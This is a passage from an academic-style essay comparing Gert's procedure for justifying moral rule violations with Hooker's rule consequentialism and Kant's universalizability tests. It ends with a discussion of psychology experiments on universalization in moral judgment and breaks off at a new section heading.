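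Even the argument about abuse eventually depends on how people rank harms. Twycross (2024), an English palliative care physician, wrote in *Assisted dying* that a change in the law should benefit more people than it harms, and that this may not be possible. Suppose a perfect study showed that a law spared 100 patients a year their last weeks of severe pain, and that one other patient a year died because of persistent pressure from her family. The law would benefit far more people than it harmed. But someone who thinks that this one death is worse than all the pain could still refuse to allow the practice, without being wrong about any of the facts.

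## Comparison with rule consequentialism

Rule consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Which consequences are best does not depend on who is judging them, so a rule consequentialist would not let each person's own ranking of harms decide whether assisted dying is wrong. The view still has a lot in common with Gert's, since both judge an act by imagining how people in general would behave under a policy.

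### Hooker's theory

Brad Hooker set out a detailed version of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He proposed that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalized it. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and the calculation includes all the losses involved in getting people to internalize the code. People who have internalized a rule know it, want to follow it, and feel guilty if they break it.

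Hooker explains the parts of this formula in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003, revised 2023). A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A code with a 60% chance of producing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of producing 50 units of harm has an expected value of 60 − 20 = 40. The available evidence must support the probabilities. Hooker prefers expected to actual results because it is unfair to blame people for following rules whose bad effects they could not foresee.

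The burden of teaching a code can change which code is best. In Hooker's example, a simple code would be worth n units once people had accepted it, and a more demanding one would be worth n + 5. But teaching the simple code subtracts 1 unit and teaching the demanding one subtracts 7, so the simple code is better, with a total of n − 1 rather than n − 2.

Hooker imagines teaching the code to children who have not learned any other morality and who naturally favour themselves and a few people close to them. If the calculation included the burden of getting adults to give up their old rules, a sexist society's attachment to its sexist rules would count as a reason to keep them.

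### How many people should accept the code

If everyone accepted and obeyed a code that forbade assault, theft and lying, there would be nobody to punish. Rules about punishment would then have no benefit, and because every rule takes effort to teach, the best code would leave them out. To avoid this, Hooker imagines a code accepted by an overwhelming majority. He suggests about 90%, which leaves enough people outside the code for punishment to matter. He admits that choosing 90% over 89% or 91% is somewhat arbitrary.

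The percentage of people assumed to accept a code can affect which rules it should include. Suppose that teaching an exception for lying to fraudsters reduces total good by 1 unit, and that the exception produces half a unit of good for every 1% of people who reject the code. At 99% acceptance, the exception produces only 0.5 units and isn't worth teaching. At 90%, it produces 5 units, a net gain of 4. The break-even point is 98%, so two philosophers who agreed about everything except the acceptance rate could disagree about whether such a lie was wrong.

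The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists a long debate over this problem. Michael Ridge disputed the fixed percentage in 2006, and Hooker and Guy Fletcher defended it against a variable one in 2008. In 2010 Holly Smith pointed out that a percentage is not enough, because the results also depend on what everyone else accepts. There will be few conflicts if the other 10% follow a slightly different code, but if their codes clash violently with the majority's, people will need many more rules about enforcement and settling disputes.

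More recently, Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have argued for asking which code it would be best to teach to everyone. Some pupils would learn it badly or not care about it, but the theorist then predicts how many instead of choosing a percentage in advance. The teachers pose a problem for this version. If they have already internalized the ideal code, somebody has to explain how. If they haven't, teaching it will conflict with what they believe, and that conflict has bad consequences.

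Gert's procedure avoids choosing a percentage in much the same way, because the estimate for world N already includes how many people would commit the violation anyway. But Smith's point still applies to Gert's procedure. For example, two people can agree that 10% of drivers would ignore a public prohibition on running red lights but disagree about whether those drivers would slow down first.

### Five differences

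| | Hooker | Gert |
|---|---|---|
| What people assess | A whole code of rules | One kind of violation |
| What they imagine | The great majority of each new generation accepts the code | Everyone knows that the violation is allowed, or that it is not |
| How they compare results | They add up well-being, with some priority for the worst off | Each person ranks the harms and benefits |
| What they look for | The best of all the possible codes | The better of two worlds |
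| How many answers they can reach | One, with a way to break ties | One, or more than one if informed people disagree |

Assessing a whole code makes it easier to notice when permissions interfere with each other. Suppose nurses may leave mid-shift if their child is taken to hospital, and also if they are too tired to work safely. A ward might cope with either permission but not with both. Someone comparing whole codes would have to consider the two permissions together, whereas someone using Gert's procedure could approve each one separately and miss the problem.

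The difference between acceptance and public knowledge is smaller than it looks, because Hooker wrote in *Publicity in morality* that his theory includes a publicity requirement on moral rules. The remaining difference is the burden of shaping people's motives, which only Hooker counts. If everyone knew that parents may not steal food for a hungry child, many parents would steal it anyway, and Gert would count their thefts and their guilt. Hooker would also count the heavy burden of bringing up people who would sooner let their children go hungry than steal, so he has an extra reason to favour an exception for these parents.

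Anyone who adds up well-being must decide how much priority to give the worst off. The encyclopedia entry compares two societies, each with a group of 10,000 people and a group of 100,000. In the first, each person in the smaller group has 1 unit of well-being and each person in the larger group has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. In the second, they have 8 and 9 units, for a total of 980,000. The first society has the higher total, but if the smaller group's well-being counts five times as much, the scores become 1,050,000 and 1,300,000, and the second society ranks higher. Any multiplier above about 1.4 would also put the second society ahead.

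Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to choose a multiplier without being arbitrary. Gert could say that informed, impartial people may reasonably choose different multipliers, just as they may reasonably disagree about how many hours of driving time a life is worth. Gert argued in 2011 that even people who cared only about pleasure and pain would have no agreed way to weigh the intense pain of a few against the milder pain of many.

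Rule consequentialism can also condemn an act that Gert's comparison allows, because it looks for the best code. Letting drivers with dying passengers go through red lights might be better than forbidding it, but requiring them to flash their hazard lights when they do so might be better still. If the best code includes that condition, a driver who leaves her hazard lights off acts wrongly. Gert's two worlds don't include this third policy. His question about morally better alternatives would probably bring in the use of hazard lights, but only if the driver thought of it when describing what she did.

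Hooker expects one answer even when two codes have equal expected value. He thinks people should then follow the code closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unforeseen effects, which are usually bad. He concedes that estimates of expected value will often be rough, so in practice his followers may be as unsure as Gert's about a motorway speed limit. But unlike Gert, they would think that better evidence could in principle show which limit was right.

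### A stranger who needs a phone

Omar is walking through a busy railway station on a January night. A tourist whose bag has been stolen asks to borrow his phone for two minutes to call her brother, who lives nearby and would come to collect her. Omar refuses because he can't be bothered. Everyone else she asks refuses too, and she spends the night on a cold bench.

Gert's procedure applies only if Omar broke a moral rule. He did not steal the stranded passenger's bag or cause the cold. He has no job that makes him responsible for stranded passengers, and he isn't uniquely placed to help, because dozens of other people have phones. Omar neglected a moral ideal but broke no moral rule, so the second step has nothing to assess.

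Under Hooker's theory, Omar almost certainly acts wrongly by not lending the phone. Suppose lending it causes him 1 unit of inconvenience and spares the tourist 50 units of misery, and teaching people to help in such cases imposes a burden of 5 units for each time they do. A rule requiring this help gains 50 − 1 − 5 = 44 units each time. The same calculation limits what the code can require. If helping her meant giving her a room for a month, the burden on Omar might be 40 units and the burden of teaching 20, because it is hard to bring people up to make such sacrifices for strangers. The rule would then lose 10 units each time.

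Gert's comparison would probably give the same result as rule consequentialism if it covered Omar's refusal. If everyone knew that people may refuse small favours to strangers in serious need, travellers would be less safe and hardly anyone would gain much, whereas if everyone knew that they may not, people would lose a few minutes now and then. The theories disagree about Omar because Gert separates rules from ideals before anyone estimates consequences.

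Gert's worry about people's freedom to pursue their own projects is a good reason not to require them to help whenever they can, but Hooker's code doesn't require this. Gert could answer that small favours add up. If 100 strangers a day each asked Omar for two minutes, he would lose more than three hours. Critics have made a similar complaint about Hooker's theory. Tom Carson argued in 1991 that it would be extremely demanding in the real world. A rule could deal with this by limiting the total help a person must give.

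Gert might object that people cannot follow a limited rule of this kind impartially towards everyone all the time, as they can follow "Do not kill". But his tenth rule includes duties that people owe only to some others, such as a nurse's duties to her patients. It is hard to see why morality could not also include a modest duty to help strangers, so Hooker has the better view of Omar.

Keulartz raised a related objection about poverty. He complained that Gert's theory makes all redistribution admirable but never something that can be expected of anyone, and so makes morality too minimal to guide public behaviour. This overstates the problem, because a government can justify taxing the rich to help the poor, and the rule "Obey the law" then requires the rich to pay. The objection is stronger where no such law exists. In a country without welfare payments, a rich man who ignored people starving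 outside his house would break none of Gert's rules, provided he was not uniquely placed to help them.

The theories also differ when helping means breaking a rule. Hooker's code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. On his view, the driver with the dying passenger probably must go through the red light, whereas Gert's procedure shows only that she may. An ambulance driver might have a duty to go through it because of her job. A friend giving someone a lift could wait for the light to change without breaking any of Gert's rules, unless she was the only person who could save the passenger.

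### Whether Gert is a rule consequentialist

Gert accused consequentialists of failing to distinguish between causing harm and not preventing it, and between preventing harm and promoting good. *Rationality, Rules, and Ideals* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Audi, 2002) collects critical essays on his theory, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's "Gert Contra Consequentialism", along with Gert's "Reply to Critics".

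Keulartz thought that Gert's theory "can be understood as a form of rule consequentialism", distinguished from other forms by the importance it gives to publicity. There is a good case for this. According to Hooker, rule consequentialism claims that people should select rules solely by their consequences and that these rules determine which kinds of acts are wrong. Gert's second step seems very similar, since under it people should prefer the alternative with the best estimated consequences.

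The features that Gert accused utilitarians of ignoring barely distinguish his view from Hooker's. For example, a government may take part of a woman's income, but a neighbour may not. A rule consequentialist can explain this by comparing a society with taxation to one in which any powerful person could collect money. A rule consequentialist can also consider emergencies and the victim's wishes, because they affect what happens when people adopt a policy. Gert's complaint works against someone who looks only at the results of a single act, which Hooker doesn't do.

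Basing morality on what rational people would agree to, as Gert did, also does not distinguish his view from rule consequentialism. Richard Brandt and Derek Parfit both argued that people choosing rules under fair conditions would choose those with the best consequences. Gert even defended the distinction between rules and ideals by pointing to a bad result, the loss of freedom.

A possible answer comes from Gert's 2011 article, where he said that the second step describes how to achieve the impartiality people need when they consider breaking a rule. On this reading, the student who cheats compares the two worlds to find out whether she would be willing to give everyone the permission she wants for herself. Her cheating is unjustified because no informed, impartial person would be willing to give everyone that permission, and the bad consequences explain why. A rule consequentialist would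 say that the consequences themselves make her cheating wrong, without referring to willingness.

This difference affects the verdict only if people's willingness can depend on something besides their estimate of the consequences, such as intention. For example, the two air crews who bomb the same munitions works cause the same deaths, but only one crew aims at the civilians. If permission to aim at civilians led to more bombing of cities, both Gert and Hooker could condemn it for that reason. But if permitting either crew's act had the same results, an impartial person who judged only by consequences could not prefer one permission to the other. Gert would then have to say either that intention was irrelevant in this case or that impartial people may care about more than consequences. The second answer would mean that he was not a consequentialist, but also that his instruction to choose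 the alternative with the best consequences was incomplete.

Differences in ranking give Gert a better defence. Hooker needs one scale of well-being to identify the best code, and Gert denied that there is a single correct scale. A critic could call his view rule consequentialism with many acceptable scales. That description fits the second step well, but not Gert's verdict that Omar may refuse to lend his phone, even though everyone might agree that requiring such help would have better consequences. A fairer description is that Gert used rule consequentialist reasoning to decide when people may break rules, within a theory that does not require them to produce the best results.

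### Whether too many exceptions would make the rules pointless

From the 1960s to the 1990s, many philosophers thought that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. Suppose the code forbids stealing, but in one case stealing would do more good than harm. Adding an exception for that case seems to improve the code, and the same is true of every other such case. Once the code has all these exceptions, it permits and forbids exactly the same acts as act consequentialism, so the rules only make the theory more complicated.

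Hooker answers that this improvement disappears when people have to learn and live with the code. A thief could easily persuade himself that one of a thousand exceptions covered him. Owners would know this and feel less secure, and teaching children the whole list would take a great deal of time and effort. The best code therefore has fairly few and simple rules, even though following them will sometimes produce worse results than breaking them.

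Gert's procedure might seem more vulnerable to collapse than rule consequentialism, because his ten questions can distinguish a large number of cases. Even if the first question has ten possible answers and each of the others has only two, the questions define 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 kinds of violation. The question about harms has many more than two answers, since harms differ in size and probability. Someone could describe her act as "breaking a promise when this does less harm than keeping it". If that kind of violation were publicly allowed, each person would go back to judging promises one at a time.

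The publicity condition gives Gert a strong defence against such a broad exception. If everyone knew that people may break any promise when they think this will do less harm, many would misjudge in their own favour and promises would be worth much less. Gert can reject the exception for the same reason as Hooker. He can also reply that nobody has to memorize 5,120 verdicts, because people learn ten questions and one comparison, much as they learn a grammar instead of a list of sentences.

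The publicity requirement protects Gert's view less well against many narrow exceptions. Suppose each exception to "Keep your promises" produces 2 units of good, and n exceptions together cause 0.1 × n² units of harm through confusion and lost trust.

| Number of exceptions | Total benefit | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
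| 30 | 60 | 90 | −30 |

If people compare each of 30 exceptions separately with a world that has none, each one gains 1.9 units and passes. But if everyone knew that all 30 were allowed, the result would be 30 units worse than having no exceptions. Hooker avoids this by comparing whole codes, and would stop at ten exceptions. People using Gert's procedure would also stop at ten if they added exceptions one by one and counted those already allowed, because the eleventh would lose 2.1 units and gain only 2. But if the exceptions protect different people, it would be unfair to let the order in which they were considered decide which ten were allowed. Gert's second step works better if people estimate the effect of each permission alongside all the others they would publicly allow, which brings it closer to Hooker's comparison of codes.

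Critics who accept that Hooker's theory avoids collapse often call it incoherent instead. They argue that a theory committed above all to producing the most good cannot consistently forbid an act that would do so. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* notes that philosophers often trace this objection to David Lyons's 1965 book *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism*. Hooker replies that neither his theory nor its followers need that overriding commitment. The followers can want above all to act in ways they can defend impartially, and think that the rules with the best consequences are the ones they can defend.

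This reply is less convincing if someone argues for rule consequentialism from the importance of good results. Hooker discusses such an argument in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, which starts from the assumption that the overriding goal of morality is to produce good consequences. Gert has a milder version of the same problem, because he said that the goal of morality is to reduce harm. The climber who secretly breaks her promise to a dying man so that a children's hospital can have his money could ask why a system with that goal should condemn her. Gert can answer that the goal explains why people have a moral system but does not require each person to reduce harm by any available means. A traffic system exists to get people to their destinations safely, but a driver may not ignore the signals whenever she thinks that would serve the purpose better.

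## Comparison with Kantian universalizability

Immanuel Kant also tested an act by imagining that other people adopted the same policy, but not to find out which policy has the best results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he derived every moral requirement from one principle of rationality, the categorical imperative, which people must follow whatever they want. Kant therefore considered every immoral act irrational, whereas Gert accepted that immoral conduct can be rational.

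### Kant's test

Kant's first version of the categorical imperative is the formula of universal law, which requires people to act only on maxims that they can also will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, including her purpose. To apply the formula, a person states her maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it, and asks whether she can will that world while still acting on the maxim herself.

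Korsgaard (1985) explains in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that a maxim can fail in two ways. If people cannot conceive of it as a universal law without contradiction, acting on it breaks a strict duty. If they can conceive of it as a universal law but cannot rationally will it as one, the duty is broader and leaves them some choice about how to fulfil it.

Suppose Omar refuses to lend the tourist his phone because he makes it a principle never to help strangers. A world in which nobody helps strangers is possible, but Omar cannot rationally will it, because he will sometimes need help to achieve his own purposes, whatever they are. Kant therefore condemns Omar's principle, which Gert's procedure doesn't cover. But this doesn't mean Omar had to help this particular tourist.

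Interpreters disagree about what contradiction Kant meant when he said that people cannot conceive of some maxims as universal laws. On the logical reading, the act would become impossible if everyone acted on the maxim. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose or with a harmonious system of human purposes. Korsgaard defends a practical reading, on which the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. The practical reading is closer to Gert's procedure, though, because both depend on how other people would react to a policy.

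### The lying promise

In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he never can. Suppose Daniel gets £500 from Grace in this way.

| | Kant's test | Gert's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "When I need money, I will get it by falsely promising to repay it" | Deceiving a lender, and later breaking a promise to her, to get £500, with no emergency |
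| What to imagine | Everyone who needs money does this | Everyone knows that people may do this, or that they may not |
| What would happen | Nobody believes such promises | If it is allowed, more borrowers lie and lenders become wary |
| What to ask | Could Daniel still get money this way? | Which world would an impartial rational person prefer? |
| Answer | No | The world where it is not allowed |

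In Kant's imagined world, "no one would believe what was promised to him", so Daniel's promise would be useless. He would will to get money with a promise while also willing a world in which such promises get nobody any money.

Gert's procedure can rule out the lie even if promises still work. Suppose that in world A, where everyone knows such lies are allowed, one borrower in ten lies and repays nothing. To break even on loans of £500, a lender would need about £556 from each honest borrower. People could still borrow by promising to repay, so there would be no contradiction, but honest borrowers would be covering the liars' unpaid loans.

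John Stuart Mill complained that Kant never found a contradiction in such cases, and showed only that universal adoption would have consequences nobody would choose. G. W. F. Hegel made a related objection about a man who keeps money deposited with him, saying that a world without deposits involves no contradiction. Korsgaard replies to both that the contradiction lies in what the agent wills. Daniel need not think a world without loans would be bad, but he relies on the practice of lending to get his £500. He is unfair because his lie works only if most other borrowers are honest.

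### Gert's objection to Kant and Hare

The nurse who left her shift to be with her son shows why Gert thought Kant had stated the requirement of impartiality "far too strongly". She can accept that other nurses are allowed to leave without wanting them all to leave.

This objection works less well against Korsgaard's version of Kant. If every nurse in that position left, she could still reach her son and so achieve her purpose. Her maxim could fail only if so many nurses left that nobody was there to treat him. Whether she would welcome the staff shortage doesn't matter in Korsgaard's version.

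Gert made the same complaint about R. M. Hare, who held that anyone who makes a moral judgment must make the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, including one in which she suffers. In Hare's example, a man has lent money to one person and borrowed from another, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors. If he thinks he ought to imprison his debtor, he must also think that his own creditor ought to imprison him. Hare argued that people who reason like this must give everyone's preferences equal weight, which leads to a form of utilitarianism.

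Gert's complaint applies to judgments about what people ought to do, but many judgments concern only what they may do. If the nurse thinks she may leave, Hare's requirement commits her to thinking that similar nurses may leave too, which is close to Gert's view. Gert differs more clearly from Hare in requiring that everyone know about the permission, a condition the student who cheats could not accept so easily.

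### Harmless acts that fail the test

Priya goes to the supermarket at seven on Sunday mornings because it is nearly empty. If everyone did this, the shop would be packed. Her plan works only because most people don't do the same, so the practical reading seems to forbid it, even though she has done nothing wrong.

Kantians usually reply that Priya has stated her maxim badly. Onora O'Neill took maxims to be the underlying principles that guide people's more specific intentions. Priya's underlying principle might be to shop when it is quiet, and everyone could act on that by spreading their trips over the week. This saves her from condemnation, but the result now depends on deciding which principle she is really acting on.

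The nineteenth-century British philosopher F. H. Bradley offered another counterexample. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help, so the maxim of helping them seems to destroy itself. Korsgaard persuasively replies that the helper wants to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty would fulfil that purpose.

Gert claimed that his formulation produces none of the counterexamples that Kant's does. He is right about Priya, because shopping early breaks no moral rule, so his procedure does not apply to it. Gert avoids the counterexample by applying his test to fewer acts. Kant could not do this so easily, because he wanted the categorical imperative to show which acts are wrong in the first place, whereas Gert starts with ten rules. Asking what people may do would help even without this restriction, since everyone already knows that they may shop at seven on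 Sunday and most people don't.

The problem can return when a harmless act does break a rule. Suppose a by-law forbids walking on park grass, and a man in a hurry crosses it once without damaging it. If everyone knew that people in a hurry may cross, they would soon wear a muddy track. The crossing fails Gert's procedure because of what many other people would do, much as Priya's trip failed Kant's test. Gert could reply that the man is taking a liberty that not everyone can have, while others walk round. This reply seems reasonable, but a Kantian would say the same, so Gert's claim to have avoided all the counterexamples to Kant's test is too strong.

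### Wrong acts that pass the test

The philosopher Paul Dietrichson imagined a woman whose maxim is to kill any baby she has that weighs less than six pounds. Every mother could act on this maxim without contradiction, so it seems to pass the universalizability test. Korsgaard objects that it isn't a proper maxim, because it leaves out the woman's reason, and a baby's weight is not by itself a reason to kill it. But she offers a better example, a parent who kills babies that cry more than average in order to get enough sleep. This maxim contains no arbitrary detail, and killing would still be possible if everyone acted on it.

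Korsgaard offers a partial solution for violence. If everyone murdered rivals to get jobs, someone who got a job this way could be the next victim, and the job is no use to him unless he is secure in it. This doesn't clearly help with the crying baby, since no baby can threaten the parent's sleep in the same way. Korsgaard admits that killing for revenge is also hard to condemn with the formula of universal law, because the killer wants only an immediate result and would get it even if everyone did the same.

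Gert can deal with all three killings. The first step removes the baby's weight from consideration, because changing it would not alter any impartial person's verdict. The second step compares a world where everyone knows that parents may kill babies to get sleep with one where everyone knows they may not. Nobody who thinks the rules protect babies could prefer the first world. If everyone knew that people may kill for revenge, feuds would spread and many people would live in fear.

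Kantians can also restrict the description before applying their test. Barbara Herman argued that people need "rules of moral salience", learned through a moral upbringing, to recognise which features of a situation require moral attention. Her rules serve much the same purpose as Gert's ten questions. Both accounts therefore require some moral knowledge before the test begins, though Gert's is easier to check because he lists the questions.

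Korsgaard (1986) describes a less violent case in *The Right to Lie*. A philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey so that he can find people who meet his criteria for a gift. A woman who doesn't qualify discovers this and lies to get the money. Her maxim passes because the philanthropist thinks the people he surveys don't know what he is doing, so he would not expect her to lie even if everyone in her position lied. Korsgaard accepts that she cannot show that the lie is impermissible, though she thinks it would be better for the woman to tell him that his method is sneaky.

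Gert's procedure gives a more plausible verdict. If everyone knew that people are allowed to lie to disguised donors, the donors would have to investigate every answer or give up, and the people they wanted to help would lose money. Gert's comparison includes those losses even though the woman's own lie would still work.

### Whether wrongness should depend on predictions

A Kantian can object, like a follower of Ross, that Gert gives the wrong reason for such verdicts, since Daniel wrongs Grace whatever other borrowers would do. Korsgaard explains this with another of Kant's formulas, the formula of humanity, which tells people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. She writes that "lying treats someone's reason as a tool". Grace thinks she is deciding to make a loan when she is giving her money away. She can't agree to the false promise, because if she knew it was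 false, she would be making a gift or only pretending to believe Daniel.

This objection is more serious than the difficulty of making predictions. Suppose people were so honest by habit that nobody's behaviour would change if everyone knew that false promises were allowed. World A and world N would then contain the same loans and the same few lies. If only the differences between the worlds count, Gert's second step would give no reason to prefer world N, even though Daniel would still have cheated Grace out of £500.

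Gert could answer that the worlds would differ in one respect, because in world A Grace would know she had no grounds for blaming Daniel. He could add that common morality is for fallible people, who would be tempted by such a permission. Both points help him reach the right verdict, but neither explains why the wrong to Grace should depend on how easily other people are tempted. The formula of humanity gives a better explanation of that wrong.

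The Kantian account also requires some predictions. Someone applying the formula of universal law has to predict, for example, that lenders would stop believing promises. Korsgaard even suggests that if people regularly murdered their rivals for jobs, employers might keep the names of candidates secret. Her predictions are often easier than Gert's, however, because she assumes that everyone with the relevant purpose acts on the maxim, while Gert has to estimate how many people would do so if they knew they were allowed.

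Korsgaard also wants the test to give everyone the same result, whatever their other desires. She therefore rejects an interpretation that relies on facts about what else people want. Gert allows such facts to matter, which makes it easy for him to condemn revenge killing.

### The murderer at the door

In a short 1797 essay replying to the French writer Benjamin Constant, Kant discussed a case in which a murderer asks whether your friend is hiding in your house, and only a lie might save your friend. According to *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025), Kant's thesis is that you must answer truthfully if you answer at all. Kant added that a liar might be responsible for unexpected results. If you say that your friend has gone out, and he has slipped away without your knowledge, the murderer may leave, meet him in the street and kill him. Kant thought that others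 could then justly accuse you of causing his death.

Korsgaard argues that the formula of universal law permits this lie. The murderer is presumably hiding his purpose, so he assumes you don't know who he is. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still expect the truth from you. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes this result by arguing that a maxim normally concerns the actual circumstances rather than the agent's beliefs about them. If everyone who in fact faced a murderer lied, whether or not they knew it, he would have no reason to believe anyone's answer.

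The formula of humanity is stricter, and Korsgaard thinks it rules out every lie. She proposes treating it as an ideal for ordinary life that people may depart from when following it would make them tools of evil. Even then, the formula of universal law limits what they may do. She finds some support in Kant's lectures on ethics, where he called a lie a "weapon of defense" for someone who could not save himself by staying silent.

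Gert needs no separate principle for dealing with evil. In the first step, you describe the act as deceiving someone in an emergency to stop him from killing an innocent person, when silence would lead him to search the house. In the second step, you imagine everyone knowing that such lies are allowed. Murderers would trust people's answers less, and some people would lie to harmless visitors by mistake. But innocent people would hardly ever need a murderer to believe them, and some potential victims would survive. It is hard to imagine an informed, impartial person preferring that everyone know such lies are not allowed, so the lie is strongly justified.

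Korsgaard and Gert disagree more if the murderer announces what he wants. Korsgaard says that her universal-law argument then no longer works, because if everyone lied to self-declared murderers, he would expect a lie. She thinks you should refuse to answer, and may lie only if he uses force to get an answer. Gert's procedure still permits the lie. Even if only one such murderer in twenty believed what he heard, lying might save one victim in twenty and would do almost no harm.

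Most people think you should lie to the murderer, not merely that you may. Korsgaard bases this on a duty to help others and on self-respect, since you should not let him use your honesty for an evil purpose. Gert reaches a similar conclusion differently. Telling the murderer where your friend is hiding would make a death much more likely, so it may break the rule against killing. Whether you must lie instead of staying silent would depend on whether you were uniquely placed to save your friend without a significant sacrifice.

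### Kant's publicity principle

Kant came closer to Gert's second step in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he proposed that an act affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not make her maxim public without defeating her own purpose. Korsgaard applies this principle to the murderer too. Announcing in advance that you will say whatever is necessary to hide a victim would make no difference to a murderer who thinks you don't recognise him.

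The publicity principle resembles Gert's condition because applying it means considering what would happen if people knew about a policy, without assuming that they all follow it. Gert requires only the general permission to be public, so the undercover officer can still hide her lies from the gang.

The tests also have different standards for failure. A maxim fails Kant's publicity principle if making it public would defeat the agent's own purpose, whereas Gert considers the effects on everyone. Kant recognised that this limits what his principle can prove, because someone with overwhelming power does not need to hide an unjust policy and may pass just because nobody can stop him. A warlord can announce that he will take half of every farmer's harvest and still collect it. He fails Gert's second step because no impartial person would want everyone to know that people with enough soldiers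 may do this.

Kant used the publicity principle to condemn rebellion, arguing that rebels could not announce their plans without ruining them. But a ruler can safely announce that he will execute rebels. Gert's procedure can give a different result. If everyone knew that people may overthrow a ruler who murders his subjects, some would rebel by mistake and others would start civil wars, but rulers would also have a reason not to commit murder. Informed and impartial people might disagree about which of these effects matter more.

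Gert grouped the Golden Rule with Kant's formula of universal law as an often misleading slogan. The Golden Rule does not mention publicity. Kant thought it inadequate because, as Korsgaard notes, a man might gladly give up other people's help if this excused him from helping them. The rule has the same weakness in cases of deception, since a gambler who enjoys a clever swindle, even as its victim, could follow it and still cheat Grace. Gert's procedure would require him to include her wish to be repaid in the description of what he did, and his own taste for being swindled would not replace it.

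## Experiments on whether people and language models reason this way

Gert claimed to describe how people already decide whether someone may break a moral rule, a claim psychologists can test. The closest studies were testing other theories, so each matches only part of his procedure. Most examine a form of universalization in which people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which resembles his second step.

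### A new fishing hook

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told people about 20 vacationers who fish in a lake. A new hook lets its user catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He has asked the others and learned that none of them will use it.

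In the low-interest version, the others already have enough fish and don't want the hook. In the high-interest version, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. John's own fishing does no harm in either version. Another experiment compared a lake where the fish were at risk with one where they were not. In a third, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If everyone used the oil, it would destroy the fish but would not hurt his business.

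| Version | Others who want to do it | Result if they all did | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook, low interest | None | Not applicable | 76% |
| Hook, high interest | All | Fish die out | 44% |
| Hook, fish at risk | All | Fish die out | 51% |
| Hook, fish not at risk | All | No harm | 93% |
| Motor oil, low interest | None | Not applicable | 71% |
| Motor oil, high interest | All | Fishermen lose, John does not | 42% |

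The difference between the first two rows supports Gert against Kant and Hare. Someone who imagined everyone using the hook would expect the fish to die out in both versions, and would have no reason to judge them differently. Someone who imagined everyone being free to use the hook would expect the fish to die out only if the others wanted to use it. Levine and colleagues likewise note that everyone is free to become a dentist, though society would collapse if everyone did.

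The motor oil results fit Gert's procedure better than Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant, which asks whether John could still achieve his purpose if everyone acted as he does. He could, and 90% of a separate group agreed that he would be no less likely to achieve it. Participants still objected more when the fishermen wanted the oil too, presumably because of what would happen to the fishermen.

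Levine and colleagues expressed their theory as a formula. Let U(n) be how well things go for the group if n people use the hook, and let i be the number who would use it if they felt free to. The probability that someone finds John's act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(i)] + β)).

Like Gert's second step, the formula compares two worlds, one where everyone feels bound not to use the hook and nobody uses it, and one where everyone who wants to use it does. The value of τ sets how much the difference between the worlds affects people's judgment, and β sets how inclined they are to object when there is no difference. With β = −1.15, P is 76% if the worlds are equally good. If the second world is worse and τ times the loss is 1.4, P falls to 44%.

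Those are the percentages in the first two rows, but two adjustable values can match any two percentages. In a later, harder test, each participant judged John's act with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 other people interested in the hook. Some participants read that the fish would die out once seven people used it, and others read that this would happen at 13. Acceptance fell fastest near the threshold each group had read about, and the same values of τ and β fitted both groups well.

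However, only 27% of the 350 participants in that experiment, or about 95 people, changed their answer when the number of interested people changed. Another 55% always accepted John's act, and 18% never did. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to the 27%. They had already excluded another 350 people for failing control questions. These results fit poorly with Gert's view that everyone uses the procedure.

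Gert has a partial answer. Participants learned that the town had no rule against John using the hook, and using it doesn't clearly break any of Gert's ten moral rules. Those who always accepted it may have thought, as Gert would, that a harmless act needs no justification if it breaks no rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people arrive at new rules than about how they justify breaking existing ones.

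Unfairness could also explain the results. John profits from the others' restraint only when the fish are at risk and the others want to use the hook but hold back. People who dislike free riders would therefore give the same answers without imagining a world in which everyone felt free to use the hook. In the high-interest version, 86% of respondents accepted the bad result of everyone using the hook as a convincing reason why John's act was wrong, while 56% accepted unfairness.

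Levine and colleagues also told 185 children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to accept this if no other child wanted a rock. The effect was small. Of the 180 who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer to each, 26 objected only when the other children wanted rocks, and 11 objected only when they didn't. Still, the result is some evidence against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that people reach this kind of reasoning only through formal moral theory.

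The stories also leave out much of Gert's second step. They include the harm from more people acting, but not mistakes, precautions or lost trust. They therefore cannot show whether people consider public knowledge as well as what everyone feels free to do.

### Jumping the queue

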